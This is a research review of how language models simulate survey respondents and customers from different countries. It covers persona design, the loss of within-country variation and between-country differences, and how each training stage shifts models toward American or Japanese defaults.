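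The smallest error in the table above is 0.085, so a simulation that gave all six countries the true six-country average as their answers would have beaten every combination of model and persona. On these questions, real countries differ much less from each other than simulated people differ from real ones. This kind of accuracy score mostly measures other errors, so a method can lose nearly all the differences between countries with little effect on its score.

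Detailed personas reduce the lack of variation among simulated people from the same country. When the prompt contains only the country's name, 300 simulated Kenyans all receive the same text, and only random sampling can make their answers differ. Personas give them different ages, incomes and beliefs, which spreads their answers over more of the options, as in a real population.

*DeepPersona* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the original method, reported results that fit this explanation. It gave each simulated person about 200 attributes and compared their answers with real answers to the same six WVS questions in the same six countries. For Kenya, the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.915 with a country prompt to 0.693 with these personas, while the difference in average answers was 0.455 before and 0.463 after. The simulated answers were distributed more realistically,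 but they were no closer to real Kenyans' answers on average. The paper did not test whether the personas preserved the differences between countries.

Chae and colleagues also looked at individual countries, which gave 108 combinations of country, model and persona. In 37 of them, the error was below the median, but the simulated country kept less than half of the real country's distance from the average, as measured by divergence. All 37 used short or detailed personas.

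### Narrow countries look far apart

Some of the exaggerated difference between countries under a bare country prompt may come from the model narrowing the range of answers within each country. Suppose that on a 10-point question, people in one country are spread evenly over the answers 2 to 6 and people in another over 4 to 8, so the averages are 4 and 6. If a model makes everyone in the first country answer 4 and everyone in the second answer 6, both averages are right, but the simulated countries share no answers, whereas the real ones share three. The CDP is 250 percent, although the only error is that the model has removed the variation within each country.

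Abels and colleagues found that country prompts produce much less varied answers than real people in the same country give. The figures of 184 to 501 percent probably combine this reduced variation with real exaggeration, like that in the 2023 example of Russians and premarital sex, and CDP cannot separate the two.

Studies that compare only countries' average answers have found flattening instead. Eriksson and colleagues collected four models' predictions for 90 societies, and the standard deviation between societies was 43 to 49 percent of the real one. If divergence grows with the square of the gap between societies, the CDP would be about a fifth to a quarter. That is similar to the result for Chae's detailed personas on the WVS, even though Eriksson's prompt named only the society.

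Within a society, the four models' ratings of the 150 scenarios varied more than real respondents' ratings did, but the models understated the differences between societies. They still did so when Eriksson and colleagues changed the response scale or asked directly how appropriate a behavior was. The study can't show whether the models learned too little about each society or learned more than these prompts bring out.

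The same kind of prompt can produce simulated countries that are both too different and too alike. Their answers overlap too little because simulated users within each country answer alike, but the countries' averages may still be too close together. Checking the averages and the spread within each country separately would show which problem a dataset has.

### Attributes drawn without regard to country

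The flattening in Chae's detailed personas likely comes partly from how the personas were built, rather than from the models. The researchers drew attributes from the same fixed list for every country, so a simulated Kenyan was as likely as a simulated German to be secular, hold a degree or have a given political leaning. Real Kenyans and Germans differ in these respects, which explains part of the gap between the two countries' answers. Only one line of each detailed prompt was specific to the country. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the strong flattening may partly reflect this design.

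By contrast, the original DeepPersona method draws a few basic facts, such as age and occupation, from tables. A model then writes the person's values, life story and interests in turn, basing each on everything already in the profile, including the country. A Kenyan profile could therefore differ from a German one in many ways. A separate test would be needed to show whether the method preserves real differences between countries or produces stereotypes.

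Asseri and Asseri tested a model with matched Saudi and American personas. When the prompt named only the country, the model reproduced 96 percent of the difference between the two countries that Hofstede published. Adding age and gender lowered this to 85 percent. In Arabic, the same addition lowered it from 81 to 57 percent. Even two ordinary facts that are the same for both countries can therefore weaken the effect of the country's name, at least in this model.

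Wang's study of European Social Survey respondents instead took every attribute from a real person in the country. The spread between the simulated countries' averages was 22% of the real spread when the prompt gave country, gender and age, and 28% when it gave a full profile of 20 facts. Adding detail from real people did not flatten the countries any further, which supports the view that Chae's sampling caused much of the flattening. But the flattening was still severe with the full profile, and the countries' ranking was less accurate.

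### One large step from the country's name

To find out which part of a profile the model uses, Wang added and removed pieces of it. The main measure is the correlation between real and simulated country averages on each question, where 1 means that the simulated averages line up perfectly with the real ones. These are the medians over 42 questions for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Information in the prompt | Median correlation |
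|---|---|
| Gender and age | −0.03 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.52 |
| Full profile of 20 facts | 0.44 |

Nearly all of the accuracy came from the country's name. Adding political identity to the short profile lowered the correlation, and so did adding education, work and income. Even on questions about income, the model did worse when it was given the respondent's income. These details changed the model's answers, but not in the way they relate to attitudes in real populations.

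Wang also gave every respondent the wrong country and left the rest of the profile unchanged. On questions whose numbers run in the expected direction, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 when the prompt named the right country, 0.40 when it named none, and 0.34 when it named the wrong one. The model therefore responded to the particular country in the prompt. But the answers given under the wrong country did not simulate that country well either, and matched it barely better than they matched the real one.

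The 0.40 without a country name shows that the profiles themselves contain some national information. A simple classifier could identify the country from such a profile 29 percent of the time, versus 3 percent by guessing, because national samples differ in things like schooling and marital status. Chae's detailed personas lacked this information by design.

Wang concludes that the model starts from an assumption tied to the country's name and does not revise it based on facts about the respondent. The individual answers fit this account. The standard deviation of answers within a simulated country was about 0.6 times the real one, and in a repeated run, 95 percent of the variance within countries was random variation between runs rather than differences between the simulated respondents.

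A model that simulates a country's averages well therefore may not simulate its individuals well. Switzerland had one of the better matches between real and simulated averages over the 42 questions, with a correlation of 0.91 against 0.75 for Israel. But the model distinguished individual Israelis better than individual Swiss people. The correlation for individuals was 0.077 in Israel, the highest of the 30 countries, and 0.014 in Switzerland, both too low to be useful.

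Wang's study used two small models and English prompts, and all its countries except Israel are European. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) extends the finding about individuals to the WVS and to commercial models. Four models predicted respondents' answers 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points less accurately than a simple lookup based on demographic groups. The gap was largest for Claude Haiku, which got 17.0 percent right, compared with 38.8 percent for the lookup.

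What a model assumes from a country's name can still be informative about how countries compare. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports that Claude reproduced a substantial part of the variation among the 27 EU states on one outcome, although its estimates were too low on average. Wang's experiments can't determine whether such results come from knowledge of surveys or from national stereotypes that happen to be roughly right.

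### Personas made from survey answers

If models make poor use of demographic facts, a persona could state the person's values directly. Abels and colleagues tried this after finding that their "typical human" landed in Catholic Europe on the Inglehart-Welzel map and that country prompts stopped short of the real countries. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw real WVS respondents from the target country, for example Moldova.
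2. Turn each respondent's answers to the ten questions behind the map into short sentences that begin with "You". These ten sentences are the persona.
3. Ask the model a different survey question and record the probability that it gives each option.
4. Average these probabilities over all the personas to get the simulated Moldovan distribution.

The wording of the sentences matters because a model told that someone opposes homosexuality may treat that person as conservative about everything. Abels and colleagues therefore instructed the model that wrote the sentences to guard against such generalizations. Personas written without this instruction were less accurate.

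The tests covered 12 models and 35 other WVS questions in ten countries. In most combinations of model and country, the value personas came closer to the country's average answers than country prompts or demographic personas did. The gains were largest in countries such as Ghana, where the other methods did worst, so the gap in accuracy between Ghana and the United Kingdom shrank considerably. Accuracy improved on most individual questions, and a fairly small number of personas was enough for most of the gain.

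Adding the person's nationality made a large difference to demographic personas but only a modest one to value personas. This supports Wang's account, because the model has to rely more on assumptions about the country when the rest of the profile contains little information about the person's values.

Some of the 35 test questions, however, are similar to the ten in the persona. The persona describes how important God is to the person, and the test asks about the importance of religion and attendance at services. The persona also covers abortion and homosexuality, while the test covers divorce and suicide. Part of the gain probably comes from these similarities. The value sentences also don't help for every country. The one on material versus post-material priorities improved the results for Japan and Sweden but made them worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

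Value personas still gave answers that were too uniform. Raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes unlikely answers more likely, would spread them out, but it also shifts the average answer. Abels and colleagues corrected for this with the formula

new share of option k ∝ (old share)^(1/T) × exp(β × k)

where k is the option's number, T above 1 spreads the answers, and β is whatever value brings the average back to where it was. Suppose that a model gives three options 2, 90 and 8 percent, an average of 2.06. With T = 2 and no correction, the shares become 10, 69 and 21 percent, and the average rises to 2.10. With the correction they become 12, 70 and 18 percent, and the average is 2.06 again. The researchers set T for each question by using the real answers to the other questions, and the resulting spread was much closer to that of real people. The correction cannot improve a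 wrong average. If the simulated Ghanaians are too Western before it, they are equally so afterward.

Both parts of the remedy need real survey data, because the personas consist of real people's answers and the correction depends on how varied real answers are. A developer can use the method to extend a Ghanaian survey to new questions, but not to simulate a country without survey data. Abels and colleagues also caution that better national averages do not imply accurate predictions for individuals.

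### What a longer backstory can repair

The argument for longer backstories is that models fall back on stereotypes when they have too little information about a person. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) found that simulated personality scores came closer to human ones as profiles became more detailed and realistic, and it attributed most reported problems, including bias and lack of diversity, to missing detail. But Chae's personality test shows that personas can match human scores more closely and still lose national differences. The detailed personas had the lowest error for all four models, yet they kept only 31 to 59 percent of the divergence between Argentina, Australia and India.

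Backstories can make simulated people's opinions more varied, but a short one may provide most of the benefit. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, compared five levels of backstory detail in seven models on 100 open-ended questions. A single sentence giving an occupation produced most of the increase in the range of opinions. Adding name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently help and reduced the range in some models, while a biography of about 150 words brought a further small gain. Yao did not measure whether real people hold these opinions.

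The source of a persona's details seems to matter more than their length. When a model invents the details, it adds its own tendencies to the person. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that personas became more positive as models invented more of their details, and that words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were frequent. If every simulated country is full of proud, community-minded people, answers about happiness and national pride are likely to be less accurate, and the countries may become more alike. *Anamnesis* (2026) describes a platform on which base models write long life stories in reply to interview questions, and researchers then select stories to match a population's demographics. The questions come from the American Voices Project, so matching age and income alone would not make the stories representative of Kenya.

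Facts about respondents improve a model's predictions only if the model has learned how those facts relate to attitudes. About 70 percent of the respondents in the 90-society survey of everyday behavior were students. When Eriksson and colleagues told GPT-5 to predict students' ratings, the correlation between predicted and actual country differences rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

Information about what the person thinks is more useful. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) built personas from 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of a survey's questions and predicted the rest. Accuracy rose with the share used. Wang cites an earlier study in which models given people's own interviews or survey answers reproduced their responses 82 to 86 percent as consistently as the people did two weeks later. A backstory based on such information can make a simulated individual more accurate, but someone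 has to interview or survey the real person first. An invented backstory can make simulated Kenyans more varied, but it gives the model no new evidence about what Kenyans think.

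## What each stage of training does to national differences

A model's Western default could come from its pretraining text or from its later training as an assistant. Researchers can test this by asking a base model and the versions trained from it the same questions. In several tests, the largest change came with supervised fine-tuning on example prompts and answers. But the tests measure different things, including agreement with Americans, variation within a country and the country a model picks as an example, and only some of the changes favor the West.

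### Agreement with Americans before and after

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) is an early comparison of two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with seven assistant versions built on them. It used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Nigeria, Germany, Australia and Brazil had all answered. It measured how much closer each model's answers were to those of Americans than to those of people in each of the other six countries.

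For the Llama 2 base model, agreement with Americans was 0.3 percentage points higher than with Jordanians and 1.4 points higher than with Chinese people, but 2.5 points lower than with Nigerians. In the chat version, agreement with Americans was higher than with all three groups, by 4.5 points for Jordanians, 3.1 for Chinese people and 3.5 for Nigerians. The other models showed similar changes, and all of them shifted from higher agreement with Nigerians to higher agreement with Americans. Agreement with Germans, Australians and Brazilians did not fall behind agreement with Americans in this way, so the training also favored some countries outside the English-speaking world.

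These shifts are small, and the starting point is hard to interpret. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that most base models split their answers nearly evenly, so the initial closeness to Nigerians may only reflect how evenly Nigerians split on these questions. If so, some of the change could come simply from the chat models giving definite answers.

Ryan and colleagues also had the models guess a secret word from transcripts of a game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. The base models did about equally badly with all three groups. Supervised fine-tuning of Mistral raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English, while preference tuning made much less difference.

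Preference tuning often relies on a reward model, which scores candidate responses so that the assistant can be trained to produce high-scoring ones. If the preference records contain a national bias, the reward model can learn it. The researchers gave one such model, Starling 7B, a question about where the assistant was from and had it score the reply "I am from" followed by each country's name. English-speaking Western countries got higher scores than countries in Africa and the Middle East. The researchers then took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the model score answers naming each of 181 countries. The resulting ranking closely matched Americans' opinions of foreign countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93.

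The assistant trained with this reward model did not adopt its ranking. The assistant's preferences, measured by the probability it assigned to each answer, resembled those of other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues infer that the training prompts rarely involved opinions about countries, so the reward model's bias had little opportunity to affect the assistant. Such a bias would have more opportunity to do so if the prompts concerned religion or family duties.

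### Variation among people in one country

A model could agree equally with Americans and Nigerians and still make all its simulated Nigerians alike. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tracked this loss of variation through training. The test used 10,000 answers from WVS respondents in twelve countries to six questions about the importance of family, men as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable.

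For each answer, the model received a persona of about 60 words based on the real respondent and had to return a single number. The persona stated the person's age, gender, country, religion, trust in others and involvement in community life, along with a rough position on both axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. The main measure is

dispersion retention = standard deviation of the simulated answers / standard deviation of the human answers

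Ziaei calculated retention, the standard deviation of simulated people's answers divided by that of real people's answers, for each question in each country and averaged the results. If real Kenyans' answers have a standard deviation of 3 and simulated Kenyans' answers have one of 1.5, retention is 0.5. A value of 1 means that simulated answers vary as much as real ones, 0 means that all simulated people give the same answer, and anything above 1 means that simulated people differ more than real people do.

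The table shows one model at successive stages of training, from the Llama 3.1 70B base model to the openly released Tulu 3 models built on it. The last row shows the preference-tuned version after Ziaei trained it further on survey answers. The WEIRD countries are Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, and the others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

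| Stage | Accuracy | Retention, all countries | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference tuning | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference tuning plus survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

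Supervised fine-tuning halved the variation and raised accuracy by less than one point. It also created the gap between the two groups of countries, which was absent in the base model. The later general stages changed little.

The base model's 1.22 is too high, and some of that variation is noise, since its answers were on average farther from the real respondents' answers than the supervised version's were. Even so, its answer distributions were closer to the human ones than any other model's in the study, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.52. The test may exaggerate the drop because the base model received the persona and question as text to continue, while the later versions received them as chat instructions. It may also do so because all the figures in the table come from runs with the randomness set to zero, and Ziaei did not check whether the supervised version would vary more at a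 normal setting.

Dispersion retention measures how much answers narrow, not which answer they move toward. It would be 0 if every simulated Nigerian gave the same answer, whether that was the most common answer among Nigerians or among Americans. The gap between WEIRD and other countries is therefore a difference in how much disagreement survives within each country. It doesn't show that simulated Nigerians became more American. Dispersion retention also doesn't measure differences between countries, although the paper's subtitle refers to "cross-cultural variance".

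### What training on survey answers adds and removes

Ziaei tuned Tulu 3 on real survey answers, using 100,000 preference records from 15 WVS questions that were separate from the six test questions. In each record, the preferred response was the respondent's own answer, and the rejected one was another respondent's different answer to the same question. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 49.7 to 57.9 percent, the best result in the study, and the simulated distributions moved closer to the human ones, but dispersion retention fell from 0.64 to 0.50.

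The figure was 0.11 for Nigeria, 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.25 for Kenya, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the five WEIRD countries. Accuracy would not have revealed this gap, because the model got 60.9 percent of Nigerians' answers exactly right, more than for any WEIRD country (53.1 to 58.9 percent).

Accuracy, like the scoring of forecasts against role-play, rewards a single best guess over a realistic spread of answers. If 60 percent of the people who fit a persona answer 1 and 40 percent answer 4, always answering 1 is right 60 percent of the time, while answering at random in those proportions is right 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

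A baseline that always gave the most common answer to each question, with no persona and no language model, was right 52.6 percent of the time. Of the eleven models without survey training, only GPT-4o did better, at 52.8 percent. A second baseline, which gave each country's most common answer to each question, was right 63.2 percent of the time, more than any model, with a dispersion retention of zero. It has an advantage because it takes those answers from the same data it is scored on.

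Some narrowing is unavoidable when a model makes one best guess per persona, since people with identical personas still disagree. Ziaei estimated that an ideal predictor giving the average answer for each persona would retain about 31% of the human standard deviation. The survey-trained model retained much more than the corresponding figure for each WEIRD country, but less than it for Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria. In those three countries, its answers failed to reflect differences between personas that predict different human answers.

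On one question, the narrower range of answers also moved the averages. Asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), the survey-trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents. This is the most common answer worldwide, but the real average is 3.44 in Kenya and 2.31 in Bangladesh. Because no answer can be below 1, leaving out the minority who answered higher lowers the average. A researcher who compared only averages could interpret this as a drift toward Western values, even if the model had only given each country's majority answer. GPT-4o's answers to this question also showed no variation. Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model that Ziaei trained on survey answers with the same method, gave answers that varied slightly more than real people's, so the method alone does not explain the uniform answers.

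### Attempts to restore the disagreement

Making the survey-trained models answer more randomly hardly helped. When Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1.0, Tulu 3 changed 3.7 percent of its answers and its dispersion retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51. Qwen changed 7.1 percent of its answers and its retention rose from 0.62 to 0.65. The distance to the human distributions barely changed for either model. The correction by Abels and colleagues uses temperatures above 1, which Ziaei did not test, so these results do not rule out that it works.

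Mixing two models worked somewhat better. For 5 percent of the simulated respondents, Ziaei replaced Tulu's answer with one from a Qwen model that had not been trained on survey data. On data held back for this test, retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and accuracy fell from 58.3 to 57.0 percent. Nigeria's retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36, still far below that of the WEIRD countries. Ziaei calls the Qwen model "unaligned", but its developer had already trained it to follow instructions. Alone, Qwen was right only 39 percent of the time, so some of the added variation is probably error. But the distance to the human distributions also fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51, which random errors alone would be unlikely to cause.

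Asking for a distribution had a much larger effect. In a smaller test, GPT-4o estimated the share of people matching each persona who would choose each option, and the researcher drew one answer at random from those shares. Retention rose from 0.77 to 1.32 for WEIRD countries and from 0.49 to 1.35 for the others, which closed the gap but made answers in both groups vary too much. Accuracy dropped by 12 points, partly for the reason given above. This suggests that GPT-4o's uniform answers about non-WEIRD countries depend on how it is asked, and that training did not remove all its information about disagreement there.

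Reinforcement learning on survey questions did not solve the problem either. Ziaei first rewarded Qwen for exact matches, which changed almost nothing. A second version rewarded each answer according to how common it was among real people in that country. Retention fell to 0.21, because a model maximizes this reward by always giving the most common answer. A reward for matching a whole population would have to score a group of simulated answers together.

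Qwen 3.5 9B is also the main exception to the unequal narrowing. Before survey training and after most versions of it, the difference in retention between WEIRD and other countries was at most 0.08, and after supervised fine-tuning on the survey, retention was 0.68 for both groups. In every other model with assistant training, the difference was between 0.20 and 0.43. Assistant training therefore does not have to produce the gap, though Qwen has other weaknesses. Without survey training, it matched only 9.9 percent of real answers on homosexuality.

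### Training on the people a model simulates worst

A developer could concentrate training on the personas that a model gets most wrong, instead of training on everyone. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tried this in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* with Bielik-11B, a Polish model, and Qwen3-4B, a Chinese one. They described 63 groups of people in China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education, and asked each model 100 times per group to rate from 1 to 10 how important God is in the person's life. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which has no data in the WVS wave they used.

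Neither model was best at simulating its home population. Qwen was worst on China, where the real average is 2.8, because it usually answered 7 or 8. The five groups that Bielik simulated worst were all American, which a simple account of Western bias would not predict. This is partly because Americans' answers are spread widely, with a peak at 10, whereas just over half of Chinese respondents choose 1, which a model can match by giving low numbers.

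Czolgowski and Iyasele then trained each model on its five worst groups, using those groups' most common answers to about 200 or more questions unrelated to religion. The table shows the average change in distance from the real answers about God, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Model and training data | Five targeted groups | Other Chinese groups | Slovak groups | Other American groups |
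|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, American answers | −16.8% | +50.2% | −10.4% | +6.3% |
| Qwen, Chinese answers | +13.9% | +27.6% | +1.6% | −13.5% |

Bielik learned to give higher numbers in general. Higher numbers fit Americans and Slovaks, who are fairly religious, but they moved simulated Chinese people away from their real answers and toward American ones. After training, the five groups Bielik simulated worst were all older Chinese people. On this question, a small amount of American training data caused Western drift in personas that explicitly named China.

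Training aimed at a population can fail to bring a model closer to it. Training Qwen on Chinese answers made its simulated Chinese people seem even more religious. Its simulated Americans became more accurate, perhaps because the training raised its answers and the most common American answer is 10. Training may also have failed with AceGPT-7B, the Arabic-trained model that Nguyen and Ahmad could not place near any Arab country.

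Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that preference tuning taught Qwen to avoid low answers about God because human raters see them as dismissive. This is a conjecture, since they did not test a version of Qwen without that training. Their study also covers only one question, and Qwen's smaller size could explain part of its failure.

### Models that prefer Japan

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) instead told eight models to pick a place themselves when answering questions such as which values shape family life or what traditional dances exist. They wrote 1,320 questions and translated them into 24 languages. Another model then identified the countries in each reply, with 98 percent accuracy in a check of 264 replies.

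About two thirds of the references were to countries where the language of the question is official. Among the other countries, five models named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the two equally often. Even in English, the models named Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times. The United States led on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history.

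To find the stage at which this preference appears, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared base models with their assistant versions, in English only. They measured how evenly each model distributed its references, using a normalized entropy that is 1 when all countries get equal shares and 0 when one country gets everything. Four versions of the OLMo models, whose developers publish the intermediate stages, give the most detail:

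| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

References to countries became more concentrated at the supervised stage, mainly on the United States and Japan, and later training only partly reversed this. The supervised versions also named more countries in total than the base models did, so a long list of countries can conceal a strong preference for two of them. The base models already named the United States often, though as in Ziaei's study, they received a different kind of prompt, here a sentence to complete.

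Supervised fine-tuning also increased references to Japan, so these results do not fit the view that assistant training shifts models only toward the West. But a model that chooses Japan as an example more often does not necessarily hold Japanese values or simulate Japanese people well. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Japan had the largest error of 14 simulated countries.

Models' defaults have also looked more Western in tests that compare them with a set of cultures. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that 33.1 percent of responses to prompts naming no country were closest to the United States and 26.9 percent to the United Kingdom. In *DiSCo* (2026), six models choosing among 12 cultures picked the British option 18.2 percent of the time and the American one 17.0 percent, about twice the 8.3 percent expected by chance. Japan's lead may therefore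 be limited to tasks in which a model has to come up with a place to write about.

### The additional American answer

Assistant training can also make a model seem more American by making it give longer answers. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked models factual questions that have different answers in different countries, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. The questions were in 12 languages and named no country. Their measure of American bias is

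US bias = share of replies that include the American answer − share expected by coincidence

The second term is necessary because countries often share an answer. Indonesia's drinking age is 21, for example, so a model that says 21 in Indonesian may be right about Indonesia. Across 32 models and the 11 languages other than English, replies included the American answer about 50 percent of the time, compared with an expected 26 percent, which gives an average bias of 0.24.

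Assistant versions had a higher US bias than their base models in every family tested. Both kinds of model received the same three neutral examples first, which makes this comparison fairer than ones where the prompt format changed. Among countries that share a language, such as Spain and Bolivia, the assistant versions tended to be more balanced than the base models.

Both changes may have the same cause. Assistant versions list more answers, and the models that added the most answers also became the most biased toward the US (correlation 0.95). When asked in Korean for an international phone code, for instance, one model gave the Korean code and added those of the United States and Japan. On average, 17.5 percent of replies contained a correct local answer and an unnecessary American one, while in 6.5 percent the American answer replaced the local one.

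A simulated respondent who must choose one option can't add an American answer to a Korean one, so this mechanism cannot explain Western drift on a survey question. It could matter when a model writes advice or candidate responses. Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated the questions and named the country. The more accurate a model was, the larger the share of its remaining errors in which it gave the American answer. This is closer to Western drift, although it concerns facts rather than values.

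### The text or the training

Supervised fine-tuning usually changes a model's answers more than later training does. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, found that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes a model's values and that preference tuning rarely changes them. Durmus and colleagues had earlier found that the amount of preference training mattered little. But preference tuning sometimes has a larger effect. In *Value Drifts*, different algorithms produced different values from the same preference data, and in Ziaei's study, preference tuning on survey answers raised accuracy by eight points.

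A national lean that appears at one stage of training may have come from an earlier one. A base model can write like many different people, and supervised fine-tuning may teach it to answer like a few of them. The model would then have learned American views from its pretraining text, and the fine-tuning examples would make it express them by default. Consistent with this explanation, Mor-Lan and colleagues found that larger base models already had a higher US bias than smaller ones, and Ryan and colleagues found that models' opinions of countries depended mostly on the base model.

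The language of the training examples does not seem to determine whether a model moves toward Americans. In the 2024 study, 13.1 percent of the supervised training text for Tülu 2 was non-English, much of it included by accident, while the examples for Zephyr were 99.9 percent English. Both models moved toward Americans relative to Jordanians, Chinese and Nigerians. Non-English examples can still contain American assumptions, especially if they are translations or replies by an earlier assistant.

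To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train one base model on two sets of examples that match in task, length and format, one written by Americans and the other by, say, Nigerians. The comparisons of general training stages described here used already released models, whose data, training method and often prompt format change from one stage to the next. Researchers would also need to test personas from several countries, because a change in a model's default might not carry over to the people it simulates. Ziaei used personas at every stage but did not report whether the errors leaned toward Western answers, which could be checked with the same data.

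## Evidence from conversations, advice and open-ended writing

Developers usually want simulated users that can do more than fill in questionnaires, such as return a keyboard, ask how to seat wedding guests or react to an assistant's advice. A model that answers surveys like a Kenyan may still not behave like one in these conversations. The best evidence comes from a customer-service test with real people in four countries. The simulated customers matched speakers of Standard American English best, but matched young speakers of African American Vernacular English as badly as they matched Indians. Studies of advice and creative writing have found Western defaults on some topics, but they did not compare the models' texts with what people in the relevant countries would write.

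Results may differ outside surveys. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that direct survey questions often draw neutral or cautious answers from models, so it turns World Values Survey items into dilemmas. For example, a question about the importance of religion becomes a choice between two workplace policies. Yao and colleagues found that role-play prompts brought models' answers closer to those of Asian communities on a questionnaire, but not consistently on open questions.

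### Real and simulated customers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 tasks from τ-Bench, a common test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o played both an online shop's agent and the simulated customer. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but would rather exchange only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. A task succeeds if the shop's database ends up in exactly the right state and the agent has given the customer all the required information. The test therefore measures how people behave in a task, not their values.

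The researchers first ran each task five times with simulated customers and sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by number of successes, from zero to five. They chose three tasks from each level and gave every human participant four of these 18 tasks. Most groups had about 40 people. The Americans were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. All the participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 18 and 34, so the comparison between countries includes only Americans of that age. Everyone wrote in English.

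To compare the two kinds of customer, Seshadri and colleagues calculated a calibration error:

calibration error = the sum, over the six levels, of (share of the human attempts at that level) × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated customers|

On the hardest tasks, simulated customers never succeeded, while Americans of all ages succeeded 30.8 percent of the time. On tasks where simulated customers succeeded 60 percent of the time, Americans succeeded 39.0 percent of the time. These gaps of 30.8 and 21.0 points average 25.9 if both levels have equal weight. Over all six levels, the error for Americans was 15.1.

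The table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34. The last two columns give the share of the customer's messages that contained a question or a polite expression such as "please" or "thank you".

| Customers | Success rate | Calibration error | Questions | Polite expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 | 12.8% | 17.4% |
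| India | 46.2% | 18.9 | 9.9% | 20.1% |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 | 8.9% | 21.4% |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 | 4.3% | 18.7% |
| Simulated | 50.0% | – | 18.8% | 39.2% |

Seshadri and colleagues simulated a customer with no nationality, removed names and personality traits from the instructions, and compared the same simulated conversations with every group. A default customer who behaves like a White American would produce the low error in the first row, but the results as a whole don't divide simply into Western and non-Western users. The gap within the United States was as large as the largest gap abroad, and Kenyans were closer to the simulation than young Black Americans were. For Black Americans aged 35 to 54, the error was 21.6, higher than for any of the three other countries.

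The differences between countries are also small for a sample of this size. Forty people with four tasks each provide about 27 conversations per level. Even if simulated customers matched a group perfectly, chance would produce an error of roughly 5 points, because the formula counts every deviation as positive. The gap between the best and worst groups in the table is 5.9 points. Seshadri and colleagues found no significant differences in success rates between countries, but they did find one between the two American dialect groups after controlling for age, education and experience with AI.

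Part of the error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that completes a task one time in ten will fail all five trial runs 59 percent of the time, so the task counts as impossible. Real customers will do better on it even if they behave exactly like the simulated ones. The reverse happens with tasks that succeeded all five times. This sorting raises the error for every group, so it can't explain why some groups have larger errors than others.

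### Polite customers from nowhere in particular

The difference is clearer in the conversations. Simulated customers used polite expressions in about two messages out of five, roughly twice as often as people in any of the four countries, and were slightly closer to Kenyans and Indians than to young Americans. They also asked more questions than any group. Young speakers of Standard American English came closest to them on this measure, and Nigerians were furthest away. Neither pattern amounts to a general drift toward American behavior, since none of the groups used polite expressions as often as the simulated customers did.

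Other comparisons with real people also found that simulated users were more cheerful. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which collected 909 conversations about math tutoring and document writing, reports that simulated users were often too polite and too wordy. In the shopping conversations, however, simulated and real customers wrote messages of similar length. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 models completed the full set of τ-Bench tasks, and the models gave more positive feedback than the people on every quality they rated. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

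Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be polite no more than once or twice per conversation. The error fell by 6.2 points for Indians, 4.2 for Kenyans and 5.0 for young speakers of Standard American English, but rose by 1.0 for Nigerians. This one-sentence instruction changed the Indian result by more than the original difference between Indians and the best-matched Americans, and moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level.

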